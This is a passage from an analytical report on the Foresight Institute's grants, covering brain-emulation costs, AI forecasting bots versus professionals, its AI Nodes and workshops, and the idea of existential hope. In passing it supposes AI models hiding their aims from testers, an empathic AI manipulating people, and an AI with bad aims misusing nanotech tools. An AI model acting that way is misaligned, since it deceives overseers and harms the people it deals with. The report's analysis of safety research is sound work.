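Scaling up the cost of mapping a mouse brain by the number of neurons probably gives too low a figure for a human brain. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse's but more than 2,000 times the volume, and researchers have to image all of it. Schons expects a first human map to cost about $100 billion with current equipment. The memo's estimate is only about $4 billion for imaging, but it assumes that engineers can combine the speed of one expansion microscopy system with the sharpness of another. Schons also hopes that a complete human emulation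 will cost tens of billions of dollars by the late 2040s. That is less than his estimate for the map alone, so he must expect equipment to become much cheaper.

### Other grants

Results from the institute's other grants in this area are harder to find. Its list of grantees does not show what Kording or Ed Boyden of MIT received money for. Boyden's laboratory introduced expansion microscopy in 2015, which explains why the institute would want to support him, but that was long before the grant. Kording works at the University of Pennsylvania, so the institute's $100,000 grant to the university in 2024 may have been for his research.

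In late 2024 the Foresight Institute also described a plan for a $20 million endowment to support several approaches to emulation at once. Even if fully funded, the endowment would pay out only $1 million a year at a 5% spending rate. It would take a century to provide the $100 million that Schons wants for emulating an insect or a small fish.

### Would emulation arrive in time?

Many brain projects can produce something useful within one to three years, such as a faster microscope or a better tracing program. But a project can reach every milestone on schedule and still contribute to something that arrives too late to affect AGI.

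Schons expects the first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s and the first human one by the late 2040s, but says the human date could slip by another 20 to 50 years. The memo predicts AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten (about 2031 to 2036). On those dates, AGI would arrive at least a decade before a human emulation. Even if AGI took until 2050, a human emulation would come first only if Schons's late-2040s date held.

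Advocates can reply that AI will shorten the schedule, as it already has for proofreading. Schons agrees that AI can speed up image analysis, but says that chemicals still need time to soak into tissue and that a delay at any one of dozens of steps can hold up the rest. The memo's author thinks that even after AGI arrives, a human emulation would take at least six months and probably more than a year.

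An emulation would also be expensive to run. The memo estimates that one would use about 20,000 advanced AI chips and cost $40,000 an hour. At five times human speed, each hour's worth of human thinking would cost $8,000, compared with about $200 for a skilled employee. The cost could fall a lot if most of the biological detail turned out to be unnecessary. At present, though, emulations look unlikely to compete with AGI, which would probably do the same work for much less.

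Emulation would have its best chance of catching up with AI if governments paused AI development. The memo's author sees a 1% chance that the world will agree to such a pause and that emulations will be useful enough to justify it. By the memo's figures, spending $100 million before AGI would make emulation arrive about nine days sooner at most, because later AI systems would quickly redo most of the work.

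These figures are guesses, and the nine days may be too few. If Schons is right that slow physical experiments cause much of the delay, those experiments are also the hardest part for later AI systems to redo. A study of how synapses change over several months would keep its value after AGI. This gives the institute a reason to prefer long biological experiments to software that AI may soon write anyway, although its preference for AI-driven projects with early results is a reason to do the opposite.

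### Could brain research speed up AI?

A discovery about how brains learn might also help AI companies build more powerful systems. A child can learn to recognise a giraffe from one picture book. If researchers found out how, companies could use the method long before anyone had emulated a human. The institute also now requires grantees to publish their results. Supporters of emulation present such discoveries as a benefit. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* lists reverse-engineering "evolution's solutions to hard computational problems" as one use of brain models.

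According to the memo's estimate, spending $100 million on emulation would bring AGI forward by only about a day on average, because neuroscience has contributed little to recent AI progress. The AI system Claude wrote most of the appendix containing this calculation. The same average could also reflect a small chance of a large effect, since a 1-in-1,000 chance of bringing AGI forward by three years averages out to about a day. Still, a $100,000 grant is a thousandth of the sum in the estimate, so the risk of speeding up AGI is probably tiny for most individual grants. The risk is higher for research on brain-inspired AI designs, which the institute also requested in 2025, because AI companies could use the results directly.

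### The interests of an emulated person

An emulation that is human enough to have a conscience may also be able to suffer, which creates a problem for the plan to use emulations as trusted workers. Someone would have to decide whether emulations could refuse a task, and whether deleting one of a hundred copies would be killing. Current scanning methods also destroy the original brain, so a living volunteer would have to die.

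Zanichelli and colleagues leave ethics and consciousness out of their report, and the memo also sets aside the moral status of emulations. Schons expects the first human emulation to combine data from many people, so it would not be a copy of any one person or have that person's memories. This reduces the worry about stolen identities, but the emulation might still feel pain. Supporters also hope that brain models will replace some experiments on living animals and help explain consciousness, but researchers might have to create a conscious being to find out whether doing so is possible.

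Lo-fi emulation may avoid part of the problem, since a program that only predicts what someone would say has less in common with a brain. But this also gives people less reason to believe that the program shares human values. In its autumn 2026 call, the institute asks for cheaper brain maps and better preservation but not for work on how to treat an emulation. A small grant could pay someone to draft rules on when researchers must stop an experiment, and there is time to do this before the 2030s, when Schons expects mouse emulations.

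## Why does it want AI to drive every project, and what else does it fund?

The Foresight Institute favours projects that use AI, which it calls "AI-first", because it wants safety research and science to speed up along with AI. It has also funded tools that automate research and forecasting, as well as work on ageing and nanotechnology. AI forecasters now roughly match the best people on ordinary questions, though Foresight's grants contributed little to this. The ageing and nanotechnology grants are much less closely related to AI safety than the grants for research and forecasting tools.

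### The AI-first rule

When the institute announced the rule in November 2025, it said it would prioritise projects with AI as "the primary engine for progress". By mid-2026 it had added a plainer test, that the project should involve "using AI to achieve X". The test concerns a project's method rather than its subject. A team using AI to search hospital software for flaws would pass, as would a chemist whose AI system chooses each experiment, but a philosopher writing a book about the rights of AI systems probably would not. The rule is a preference, but by autumn the institute had added it to its criteria for judging proposals.

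Almost every researcher now uses AI for something, so the plainer test may exclude almost no one. The original wording is much stricter, and it fits badly with some of the institute's requests. For example, the institute wants evidence on when human reviewers improve an AI system's decisions, and the most direct way to get it is to watch people at work.

Foresight Institute says it wants science and safety "to accelerate in tandem with AI". Suppose a company releases a new model every twelve months, and outside researchers need six months to test it. If AI cuts development to four months but the researchers still test by hand, the next model will come out before they have finished with the last one. They could keep up by using AI to cut testing to two months.

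This is a good reason for safety researchers to use AI, but it assumes that their work is as easy to automate as AI development. A developer can quickly measure whether a program runs faster, but nobody can check as quickly whether a model is hiding its aims. People who use one AI system to test another also have to trust the first.

### What a small grant can buy

The institute asks applicants to spend money on computing that automates their work "instead of large team budgets". Forecasting shows how much more work a grant can fund this way. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review that the Foresight grantee Benjamin Wilson posted on the forecasting site Metaculus, reports that the better prize-winning bots in an autumn 2025 tournament cost about $1.40 per question to run. At that price, $100,000 would pay for about 71,000 forecasts, enough to update predictions on 195 questions every day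 for a year. A person who spent an hour on each forecast would need almost 36 years of full-time work.

Someone still has to build the bot, but that doesn't have to take long. The makers of the ten best bots spent from less than 40 hours to more than four months of full-time work, and across all the makers surveyed, time spent was almost unrelated to score. The best five bots beat simpler ones by 5 to 11 points per question, but the underlying AI models were improving by about 0.9 points a month. At that rate, a simpler bot using a newer model would catch up in roughly six to twelve months, so a one-year grant for such a tool may achieve little unless somebody keeps updating it.

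Computing is less able to replace labour in a laboratory. In an afternoon, an AI system might propose a thousand ways to preserve a kidney, but someone would still have to freeze and thaw real kidneys to find out which worked.

### Tools for research

In its 2025 call for work on automation, the Foresight Institute asked for open-source assistants that could read papers, suggest hypotheses and run experiments. It argued that early choices about how to automate research may set norms for decades. It was particularly interested in tools that automate safety work, including alignment research, but it did not fund general alignment research.

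Lovkush Agarwal of the University of Cambridge appears to have received one of these grants. The project was to automate at least one part of AI safety research, such as refining ideas or writing code, and to study how safety researchers use AI and what obstacles they face. Another grant funded work using language models to judge whether scientific findings are likely to hold up when someone repeats the study. The institute's grants pages do not give results for either project.

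Foresight also lists Herbie Bradley of Cambridge and Adam Binksmith as past grantees without saying what it paid them to do. Binksmith works at AI Digest, a website run by Sage. Manifund says AI Digest produces interactive explainers and demonstrations of AI, including one called the Agent Village, and records $97,000 for AI Digest from four donors. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety, gave a further $550,000, according to its *Sage AI explainers*. Foresight may have paid for something specific, but it was not AI Digest's only funder.

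### The forecasting grants

More public information is available about Wilson's grant. In 2025 the institute argued that human forecasters could not keep estimates up to date for every important technology, but that AI systems could do so around the clock. According to Foresight Institute's *Automating research and forecasting*, the project was to build an open-source bot and research tools that would help people reason and that other developers could build on.

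Wilson has since posted on Metaculus an update on his grant work, surveys of bot makers and two studies of automated prompt engineering, in which software rewrites the instructions given to a model. In one study, software rewrote GPT-4.1's instructions to bring its forecasts closer to those of Metaculus's human users. The new instructions did better on that test but worse in a live tournament, scoring 2.76 points per question against 4.71 for the old ones. This suggests that forecasts closer to the crowd's aren't always more accurate. But a bot with optimised instructions came seventh of Metaculus's 65 bots the following spring, so one season's results aren't conclusive.

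Foresight Institute's *Benjamin Wilson* also lists him as running FutureEval, which compares AI forecasters with people. It is unclear how much of his work the grant paid for. Open Philanthropy's *Metaculus forecasting tournaments* records $532,400 for such comparisons, more than five times Foresight's usual maximum grant in 2026.

In the 2026 tournaments, ten professional forecasters answered some of the same questions as the bots, which could not see the professionals' answers. Metaculus then compared the professionals' combined forecast with that of ten leading bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores since 2024. A score of zero would mean the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

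| Tournament | Bot team's score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The last two scores are too close to zero to show which team was better. The professionals still had an edge as individuals, but it shrank between spring, when nine of the ten beat every bot, and summer, when only four did. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI models would overtake professionals by mid-2027. That projection was for models that all used one standard prompt, so bots with better research tools could overtake them sooner.

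Other comparisons support this, though there is some dispute. An AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. But the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, and comparing them with current systems requires a statistical adjustment that gets less reliable with time.

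Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters had worked mostly alone, although they do better in teams. Good Judgment provides human forecasts to clients, so it has an interest in the answer. *Not So Fast* also notes that forecasts by GPT-4.5, an older model, almost exactly followed the betting-market prices it was shown. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, human or AI, had reliably beaten those prices. If people and AIs both copy the prices, equal scores are little evidence of which forecasts better. The Metaculus tournaments are better evidence because people and bots answered the same questions in the same season.

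Another Foresight grant tested whether debate among different AI assistants makes forecasts more accurate. The institute has not reported the result, but later evidence suggests that real differences between the assistants matter. *AI Forecasting in 2026* recommends combining models from several companies, while two small experiments with one model playing several personalities found little or no benefit. Adding more bots does not always help. In summer 2026, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far worse than the best ten.

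Foresight wanted open tools so that accurate forecasting would not be limited to a few companies. Open-source bots are competitive, but in spring 2026 Metaculus ranked the best of them 11th of 173, and the winner's code was private. Companies also have a strong reason to improve their bots even without grants, because they can bet using the forecasts. One developer turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, though few bettors will do as well.

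Betting markets give companies less reason to work on questions that matter mainly to policymakers. A government might ask how much a law on reporting AI accidents would reduce the chance of a disaster. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that in tests about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else does. The experts its author spoke to thought AI was still behind the best people at answering them. Conditional forecasts can also mislead about cause and effect. Governments are more likely to pass such a law after a series of accidents, so a correct forecast might show more accidents with the law than without it, even if the law works. A small grant for open tools that handle these questions could still be worthwhile.

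### Longevity, biostasis and nanotechnology

The institute gives no results for longevity or nanotechnology on its grants pages, including for the fast grants of 2025. For example, it lists Mark Hamalainen of the Longevity Biotech Fellowship as a past grantee but doesn't say what his grant paid for. Another grantee, Dean Thomas, is a chemist in the Cronin Group at the University of Glasgow. He wants researchers to be able to "print" a chemistry experiment by sending a digital design to an automated laboratory, which would return standardised results. Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit, chose the idea for a program that develops ambitious research proposals. The institute reported the selection as news about one of its fellows, so it may not be a result of his grant.

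The autumn 2026 call covers similar subjects. For nanotechnology, the Foresight Institute wants AI that can design and simulate tiny machines, and equipment that makes a sample, measures it and uses the result to choose the next one. It also invites work on defences against misuse of the technology.

In longevity, the institute is especially interested in replacement, which means swapping old tissue for young. This could start with small groups of cells and extend to whole organs or even parts of the brain. The approach is attractive because surgeons can replace a worn-out part without understanding everything that made it age. The brain is harder because new tissue would not contain the memories stored in the old.

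The institute also wants to fund reversible biostasis, which means suspending life in an organ or a whole person until doctors can revive it. Storing organs this way would be useful even if nobody ever suspended a whole person. A donor heart usually lasts only hours outside the body, and a bank of stored hearts would give surgeons time to find the best match.

### Is this AI safety?

The institute did not always claim that its longevity and nanotechnology funding was AI safety work, and it exempted both fields from its AI safety criteria until mid-2026. The autumn call lists no exemption, but in it the institute describes two aims, making the arrival of capable AI go well and using that AI for important science. It presents biology and nanotechnology as part of the second aim, which suggests that it still does not regard them mainly as safety work.

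The practical objection is that the money could have gone to safety. In June the institute planned smaller grants for longevity and nanotechnology than for safety, but its autumn terms allow more for biostasis than for human empowerment or AI insurance. A donor who gives mainly to reduce AI risk might reasonably object to that.

Foresight's answer is that this science is the point of a good transition to advanced AI. A world that avoided disaster but cured no diseases would have wasted much of its opportunity. That is a good reason to value the science, but not necessarily to fund it now. If advanced AI makes research on ageing ten times cheaper, a donor who waits can fund ten times as much of it, and if the transition goes badly, the earlier work may not matter. Foresight itself says that solving longevity "might not be that difficult" after a good transition.

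It replies that people alive today need help to survive until then. Someone who would die in 2032 of a disease that doctors can cure in 2040 cannot wait for cheaper research, but biostasis might preserve them for those eight years. This is a better argument for biostasis than for nanotechnology, which the institute defends mainly for the abundance it could create.

Some of this work might also make AI more dangerous. A tool that writes code for safety experiments can also write code for experiments that make models more powerful, and software that designs nanomachines would help anyone who wanted to build a harmful one, including an AI system with bad aims. In 2025 the institute preferred automation projects with a plan to prevent misuse. It could also ask everyone who designs nanomachines for such a plan, especially now that grantees must publish their code.

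## What happens at the AI Nodes and workshops?

The AI Nodes are two shared workspaces that the Foresight Institute opened in San Francisco and Berlin on 1 April 2026. Members get a free desk, work alongside people with related interests and can attend frequent evening talks. Some can also use the institute's computers. The institute also runs workshops where 50 to 80 specialists hear short talks and plan projects together. Some people who attended in 2024 later received grants, and three of them co-wrote the brain emulation report that the institute funded. The institute has not published how many people work at the Nodes or how much computing power the Nodes have.

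### Why the institute wants grantees in one place

Since November 2025 the institute has strongly preferred applicants who will work at a Node. Grantees there get a desk and event space, and eligible projects get time on local computers. In June 2026 the institute also expected every grantee to attend one of its workshops, with travel paid. When it announced the Nodes, the institute said that people without a grant can apply for a free desk or free computing.

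Bradley Royes, who manages the Berlin Node, argued for meeting in person in an essay published on launch day. He studied cognitive science and thinks of a workspace in terms of affordances, which are features of a place that invite some behaviour without requiring it. For example, two park benches that face each other make conversation more likely. He believes people who share a room learn what their neighbours are stuck on and exchange far more information than they could on a video call. He calls this his "operating intuition" and offers no measurements.

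The best example in Royes's diary is a lunch in April, when two researchers from Ocean Protocol visited and the residents happened to have two spare sandwiches. By the end of the meal, he writes, the group was discussing whether to bring the visitors' equipment for measuring brain activity to a workshop in July. This plausibly would not have happened over email, but he wrote in early June, before anyone could know whether the idea would lead to useful research.

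Foresight Institute's *Fund the science and technology of the future*, a fundraising page, gives another reason. Most AI research happens in companies and universities, which choose subjects that suit them. The institute wants an independent place where a molecular biologist, a cryptographer and an AI researcher can work together. It also hopes to counter the concentration of talent in a few companies. Grants and free desks could help some people stay independent, but leading AI companies can pay far more, so the offer will mostly attract people who already prefer to work outside them. A workspace in San Francisco, where many AI companies have their offices, also does little to spread talent around the world.

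Shared hardware is a weaker reason to bring people together, because a group can split the cost of a cluster and still log in from anywhere. Being on site matters mainly when someone has to work on the hardware itself or use data that must stay in the building.

The preference counts against good researchers who cannot move. Many of the institute's past grantees had jobs elsewhere, including Gernot Heiser in Sydney, Florian Tramèr in Zurich and Mayank Varia in Boston. A similar applicant today would be at a disadvantage unless they could spend time in Berlin or San Francisco. The Foresight Institute partly addresses this by counting "sprints", short periods of intensive work at a Node, as presence. A professor might come for three weeks in the summer, though a parent of small children might find even that hard. The call sets no minimum length for a sprint. If a few days are enough, the preference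 excludes few people, but it also provides little of the daily contact meant to justify it.

### Berlin

The Berlin Node is in CIC Berlin, a shared office building in the east of the city. A door connects it to Æthos, a nonprofit hub for companies that want to build AI responsibly. AI Safety Berlin, a local group, works in the Æthos space and expected to have nine desks there by the summer.

On a fixed day each week, residents work at the Node, eat lunch together and then present their work. The AI Safety Berlin group joins the presentations every second week. There are also evening salons, each with a talk, questions and small-group discussion. The institute listed 14 and 15 sign-ups for two of them. It announced one, in *Foresight's AI Salon*, as a talk by Kazik Pogoda, a resident, on AI systems that monitor their own thinking, and the other as a talk on how to stop AI from wanting to kill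 people.

Royes's diary of the first two months gives a fair idea of the range of activity. In May, the grantee Aurélien Nicolas spoke about how to make AI agents trustworthy. He works on cryptographic identities for agents, which would let anyone who receives data from an agent identify the agent's owner and hold them responsible. Two days after a meetup about the decentralised web, Pogoda ran the first event organised by a resident, a twelve-hour workshop on building agents that do research. SAIGE, a group that builds up AI safety work in Germany, held its first in-person event at the Node and planned to return in September for a conference.

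Royes is paid to make the Node succeed, so his account is hardly neutral, but other organisations' announcements support parts of it. DWeb Berlin Node, part of a community that builds decentralised internet tools, advertised the May meetup at Foresight's premises and called the institute its partner. Apart Research, a past grantee, organised a Berlin hackathon on AI and biology with Royes as co-host. Other groups evidently find the Node useful, but these announcements do not show that anyone's research improved.

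Events are easy to count, but they also take time away from research. A paper or tool by residents who first met at the Node would be more convincing evidence, though two months was too short to produce one. The institute could start collecting this evidence now by asking each resident every few months whom they had worked with and how they met.

### San Francisco

Less has been published about daily life at the San Francisco Node, but its evening events are much larger than Berlin's. The Foresight Institute's launch party page, *Foresight's San Francisco AI Node*, shows 267 guests, though this may include people who signed up but didn't attend. More than 145 people signed up for a salon with the economist Robin Hanson, according to the institute's events calendar. Sébastien Krier of Google DeepMind also gave a talk. Speakers can reach many people at events this size, but the kind of contact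 is different from that at a lunch with eight people.

The two Nodes had little to do with each other at first. Naomi Brockwell, a privacy campaigner and resident of the San Francisco Node, taught a class at the Berlin Node on 27 May. Royes says this was the first time a resident of one Node had hosted an event at the other.

### How much computing do the Nodes have?

When the Foresight Institute launched the San Francisco Node, it was still building the Node's computers and looking for a systems administrator. In March it told visitors in Berlin that private computing would be "coming online soon". By October it was offering applicants access to "private compute clusters" but did not state their size.

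A Node's computing hardware determines which models researchers can run there. A model with 200 billion weights, stored at one byte each, needs 200 gigabytes of memory. A machine with two 96-gigabyte graphics cards could not hold it, but one with four could, with room for several people's work. Without knowing the number and type of cards, an applicant cannot tell whether a Node could replace rented computing or only supplement it.

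The number of residents is also unclear. The October grants page listed at least six newer grantees separately from earlier ones, but grantees may work elsewhere and residents do not need a grant. The institute said in June that it would take applications until the Nodes were full, so it presumably has a planned capacity.

### Cape Town and other sites

By October 2026 Foresight had added a site in Cape Town with the Cape Institute for Safe AI. Foresight calls the site its first community "xNode" to distinguish it from the two Nodes Foresight runs itself. It has not explained what the Cape Town site offers or how much Foresight pays towards it. When Foresight states its preference for in-person applicants, it mentions only San Francisco and Berlin, so working from Cape Town may not help a grant applicant.

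The institute also invites other groups to start Nodes. It offers suitable teams technical advice on computing, a small amount of initial funding and access to its contacts. The sites could share computing and researchers but would govern themselves, and the institute hopes they will eventually form an alternative to centralised AI development.

Royes compares Berlin's AI community to the communications networks that Paul Baran designed at the research organisation RAND in the 1960s. Baran linked each point to several others so that the network would survive the loss of any one of them. A network of Nodes could be as resilient, but only if the sites also had separate sources of money. If they all depended on Foresight, a fall in its donations could weaken every site at once. The Cape Town arrangement, with a local partner, may be less exposed to this risk than a third workspace run by Foresight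 would have been.

### Workshops up to the spring of 2024

The workshops are older than the grant program and probably influenced it. The institute held technical meetings on cryptography, security and AI in 2022 and 2023. In May 2023 it also ran a workshop on whole-brain emulation in Oxford with Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote an early plan for the field. Participants discussed when AGI and emulation might arrive and which kinds of emulation could arrive sooner with extra effort. Three months later, computer security and brain science were two of the three areas in the institute's first call for AI safety proposals.

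The meeting on security and multipolar AI took place on 14 and 15 May 2024 at the top of San Francisco's Salesforce Tower. According to Foresight Institute's published report, *2024 AGI* (2024), sixty people came, including staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Mozilla. They heard short talks, then formed groups to design projects. Sponsors, mostly from the blockchain industry, paid part of the cost for junior researchers.

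Keri Warr, a security engineer at Anthropic, gave one of the more practical talks, on how to stop thieves from copying a model's weights. The weights of a large model fill terabytes, and a small part of them is useless to a thief. Warr therefore proposed limiting how fast data can leave the computers that hold them. Copying a two-terabyte model at 10 gigabits a second would take about 27 minutes. With a limit of 100 gigabytes a day, it would take 20 days, giving the company much longer to notice.

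The seven groups made very different proposals. One wanted to build AI tools that find and repair flaws in open-source software, and to start a research group that would forecast how AI changes cyberattacks. Another designed a platform, funded by bonds and a tax on data, where governments and companies could test AI models without seeing their weights. A third proposed an international computing centre for the riskiest models, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN. A pair who wanted to prove mathematically that AI systems are safe admitted that they had no experts who knew both logic and AI safety.

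The institute does not report the outcomes of these proposals on its later pages. Its 2025 call for AI that finds software flaws before attackers do resembled the first group's idea, but many other people had similar ideas by then.

The report also lists the institute's grantees in these fields, but they already had their grants, so those grants did not result from the workshop. Three other participants, Brockwell, Lisa Thiergart of the Security Level 5 Task Force and Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford, appear among the institute's past grantees by 2026. The workshop may have helped them find a funder. It is also possible that the institute invited them because it already admired their work, and that they would have applied anyway.

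The list matches grant recipients with their projects. It confirms that Tramèr received the grant to examine cryptographic protections for AI, and that the test of hacking ability was Esben Kran's work at Apart Research. It also describes FAR AI's plan to measure how the effort needed to break a model changes with the model's size and training. If defences become relatively weaker as models grow, companies will need new methods before they build much larger systems.

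### The brain emulation workshop

A week later, more than sixty people met at Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley. *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (Rao, 2024) describes two days of talks, after which participants voted on the approaches they had heard about and split into groups to examine them. Each group estimated what its approach would cost and how long it would take.

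| Approach | Estimated cost | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed emulation of a human brain | $2–4 billion | 10 years |
| Lo-fi emulation of a mouse | At least $20 million | 4 years |
| Lo-fi emulation of a human | $1–2 billion | 7 years |
| Advanced brain-computer interfaces | Over $1 billion | Over 5 years |
| AI based on the neuroscience of empathy and cooperation | $1 million to start | 3 years |

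Rao warns that these figures are rough and that the participants did not all agree on them. The first estimate now looks much too low, since Schons later put the cost of a human map alone at about $100 billion, at least 25 times what the group allowed for the map and the working model together. The group had not settled on the lo-fi figures even at the workshop, as its summary allowed up to 20 years for a comprehensive model of a human.

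The cheapest approach, in the last row, is to build AI agents instead of copying a brain. Its supporters wanted these agents to have needs of their own to keep in balance, as animals do, and a simplified model of their own attention. They hoped that an agent that could model itself would understand others better and cooperate more. The group planned a shared test of cooperative behaviour for different AI systems. It recognised that an AI that understood people's feelings without caring about them might use that understanding to manipulate them.

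This workshop has the clearest connection to a later result. Niccolò Zanichelli, Isaak Freeman and Philip Shiu all took part, the first two in the same group on detailed emulation. They later co-wrote the 2025 survey of brain emulation that Foresight partly funded. The workshop may have brought them together or convinced the institute that such a survey was needed. Rao's report came out a year before the survey, so it cannot confirm either possibility.

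Two speakers, Andrew Payne of the brain-mapping nonprofit E11 Bio and P. K. Douglas of Neurotrust AI, probably also received grants afterwards. Both are on the institute's 2026 lists of past grantees, but Rao does not include them among the grantees who presented their work.

The group on detailed emulation also discussed how to work out neurons' behaviour from a map of their connections, and Foresight has since described a grant for work on this problem. Ed Boyden and Konrad Kording are trying to learn how every neuron in a tiny worm responds to its inputs, so that they can simulate the worm's whole brain.

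In the 2024 report, the institute announced a $1 million prize for a lo-fi emulation of a mouse brain and promised details within months. *Foresight's 2025 Neuro BCI, WBE, & AGI Workshop*, the announcement for the next neurotechnology meeting, still included the prize. By October 2026, it was missing from the prizes on the fundraising page, so the institute may have dropped it.

### Workshops since then

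Foresight Institute's *Workshops* also lists 2024 meetings on longevity, space and nanotechnology. A separate hackathon that year was about institutions for a world with advanced AI. The October 2025 neurotechnology workshop was in San Francisco and had a similar format to the one in Berkeley.

On 5 July 2026 the institute and the Cooperative AI Foundation held Supercooperation, a meeting in Seoul about using AI to improve democracy. They were able to invite people who were in the city for ICML, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. The fifty participants included staff from Google DeepMind, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute, and members of the South Korean president's council on AI strategy. This is one of the few times the institute has brought government officials together with the people who build AI systems. It has not published what they discussed.

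Two weeks later the Berlin Node hosted its first workshop. According to Foresight Institute's *Secure & Sovereign AI Workshop*, the institute planned for about 80 people, who had to apply and pay for a ticket. After the talks, participants formed working groups on subjects they chose themselves, then voted on which project should receive $10,000. A vote is quick and rewards projects that other specialists understand and might join. It may also favour a good presentation over a good plan, and participants can vote for their friends.

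Participants could stay at the Node for a few weeks afterwards and continue their projects. This is sensible, because people often go home from workshops and return to their old work. The institute has not yet reported who stayed, which project won or what the winners did with the money.

The institute has published recordings of eight talks. In one, Pascal Berrang discussed zero-knowledge proofs, a way to prove a statement without revealing the information that makes it true. An AI company might use one to show that a model passed a safety test while keeping the model secret. Outsiders can learn much less about the discussions, because the institute does not allow participants to tell others who said what. This rule lets an employee of an AI company speak more freely about the company's weaknesses, but also makes it harder to trace an idea back to the workshop.

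Announcements made before an event don't reliably show who came. On launch day, Royes named six institutions whose speakers had confirmed for Berlin, but only the University of California, Berkeley and the Ethereum Foundation appear on the speaker list after the event. The other four may have sent people who did not speak.

The most recent workshop, on AI for science, was due to bring about sixty people to San Francisco at the end of September 2026.

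### Vision Weekends and the fellowship

Vision Weekends are larger and more sociable conferences on science and technology. The main one is held near San Francisco each December. The institute planned three for its fortieth anniversary, adding one in Puerto Rico in February 2026 and its first in Britain, in London, that June. The weekends include talks, demonstrations, laboratory tours, parties and a contest for $10,000 for a project. The institute says that researchers have met collaborators and investors there, but gives no figures.

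Companies can sponsor these conferences for $10,000 to $25,000. Sponsors may give a presentation if they pay at least $15,000, or $20,000 at the technical workshops. The sponsorship money helps pay for participants who could not afford a ticket. But an audience should know which speakers the institute chose and which paid, especially at workshops it describes as carefully selected.

The fellowship offers a year of mentoring and introductions, along with career advice, paid travel to conferences and help with American visas. Fellows do not get a salary or project money, and many have told the institute that getting early funding is their biggest difficulty. The institute is trying to raise money for stipends.

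On its fundraising page, the institute says it has supported 272 fellows since 2017 and accepts 6% of applicants. These figures may be right, but the page is not a careful record. An editor's question, "Anything from 2025?", was left in the text. The institute also claims there that its AI safety program has awarded at least $2 million every year since August 2023, but its tax returns show less than $1.5 million in grants of all kinds for 2024.

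Former fellows include Ben Garfinkel, who directs the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Lewis Hammond, who co-directs the Cooperative AI Foundation. Their success shows that the institute can recognise able people early. It is weaker evidence that the fellowship helped them, because a program that rejects 94% of applicants will probably choose many people who would have done well without it. The evidence is more specific for Thiergart, who now leads the Security Level 5 Task Force, because the institute helped her get an American visa.

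## What is existential hope, and what does the program do with the idea?

Existential hope is the chance of an event that would greatly increase the expected value of the future. Two Oxford researchers proposed the term in 2015 as a counterpart to existential risk. The Foresight Institute's Existential Hope program uses it more loosely, for the belief that people can build a future in which humanity flourishes. Since 2023 the program has produced scenarios, a course, a podcast and several contests. Its newsletter has more than 17,000 subscribers, but far fewer people take an active part. The program has not published evidence that its work changes what they do.

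### The 2015 definitions

Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, wanted a good definition of an existential catastrophe. The simplest is human extinction, but it gives an odd answer in some cases. Suppose a totalitarian regime rules the world for thousands of years, until a volcanic eruption kills everyone. Under this definition the eruption is the catastrophe, even though most of the damage came much earlier, when the regime took power.

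Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who introduced the idea of existential risk, had allowed for this by including any permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential in his definition. But people under the regime might have a slight chance of escape. If they do escape, the loss was not permanent, so it seems wrong to call the takeover an existential catastrophe, even though everyone had the same reasons to prevent it.

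Cotton-Barratt and Ord solve this with expected value, the average value of all possible futures weighted by their likelihood. They define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Its opposite is an existential eucatastrophe, an event after which expected value is much higher than before. J. R. R. Tolkien coined "eucatastrophe" for the sudden happy turn near the end of a fairy tale. Existential hope is the chance of an existential eucatastrophe, just as existential risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe.

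For example, suppose a free future is worth 100 points, any other future is worth nothing, and humanity has an 80% chance of a free one. The expected value is 80. If a regime then takes over and leaves people a 5% chance of getting back to where they were, the expected value falls to 4 (5% of 80), so the takeover is an existential catastrophe. If rebels later overthrow the regime, the expected value rises from 4 to 80, and their victory is a eucatastrophe.

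If the regime instead closes the last way out, the expected value falls from 4 to zero. Cotton-Barratt and Ord count this as another existential catastrophe because it destroys most of the expected value that was left. They judge a loss relative to the expected value remaining when it occurs, so a loss of 4 points would hardly have mattered before the takeover.

They think the world has probably had at least one eucatastrophe already, the origin of life. They conclude that people should look for ways to bring about more, as well as ways to avoid disasters.

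### Is hope a separate goal from reducing risk?

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, shows that one action can both reduce existential risk and increase existential hope. For example, suppose the future will be worth 100 points if governments agree a good treaty on AI and 10 if they don't. Whether agreeing the treaty or failing to agree it would be a dramatic event depends on how likely the treaty already is.

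| Chance of a treaty | Expected value now | If the treaty succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.9 | Rises by 817% | Falls by 8% |
| 50% | 55 | Rises by 82% | Falls by 82% |
| 99% | 99.1 | Rises by 1% | Falls by 90% |

When the treaty has a 50% chance, success would be a eucatastrophe and failure a catastrophe, so a diplomat who makes the treaty more likely both reduces risk and increases hope. At 99%, people already expect the treaty and only its failure would change much, so the same work reduces risk. At 1%, it increases hope. But in every row, raising the chance of a treaty by one percentage point adds 0.9 points of expected value. A funder who wants to do the most good should therefore care about how much a project can change the odds, not whether it counts as reducing risk or increasing hope.

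The idea of existential hope can still draw attention to opportunities that a list of dangers would leave out. If humanity never settles space, there may be no particular moment when something goes wrong, so nobody would naturally call it a catastrophe. Greaves mentions space settlement, human enhancement and friendly advanced AI as possible future eucatastrophes.

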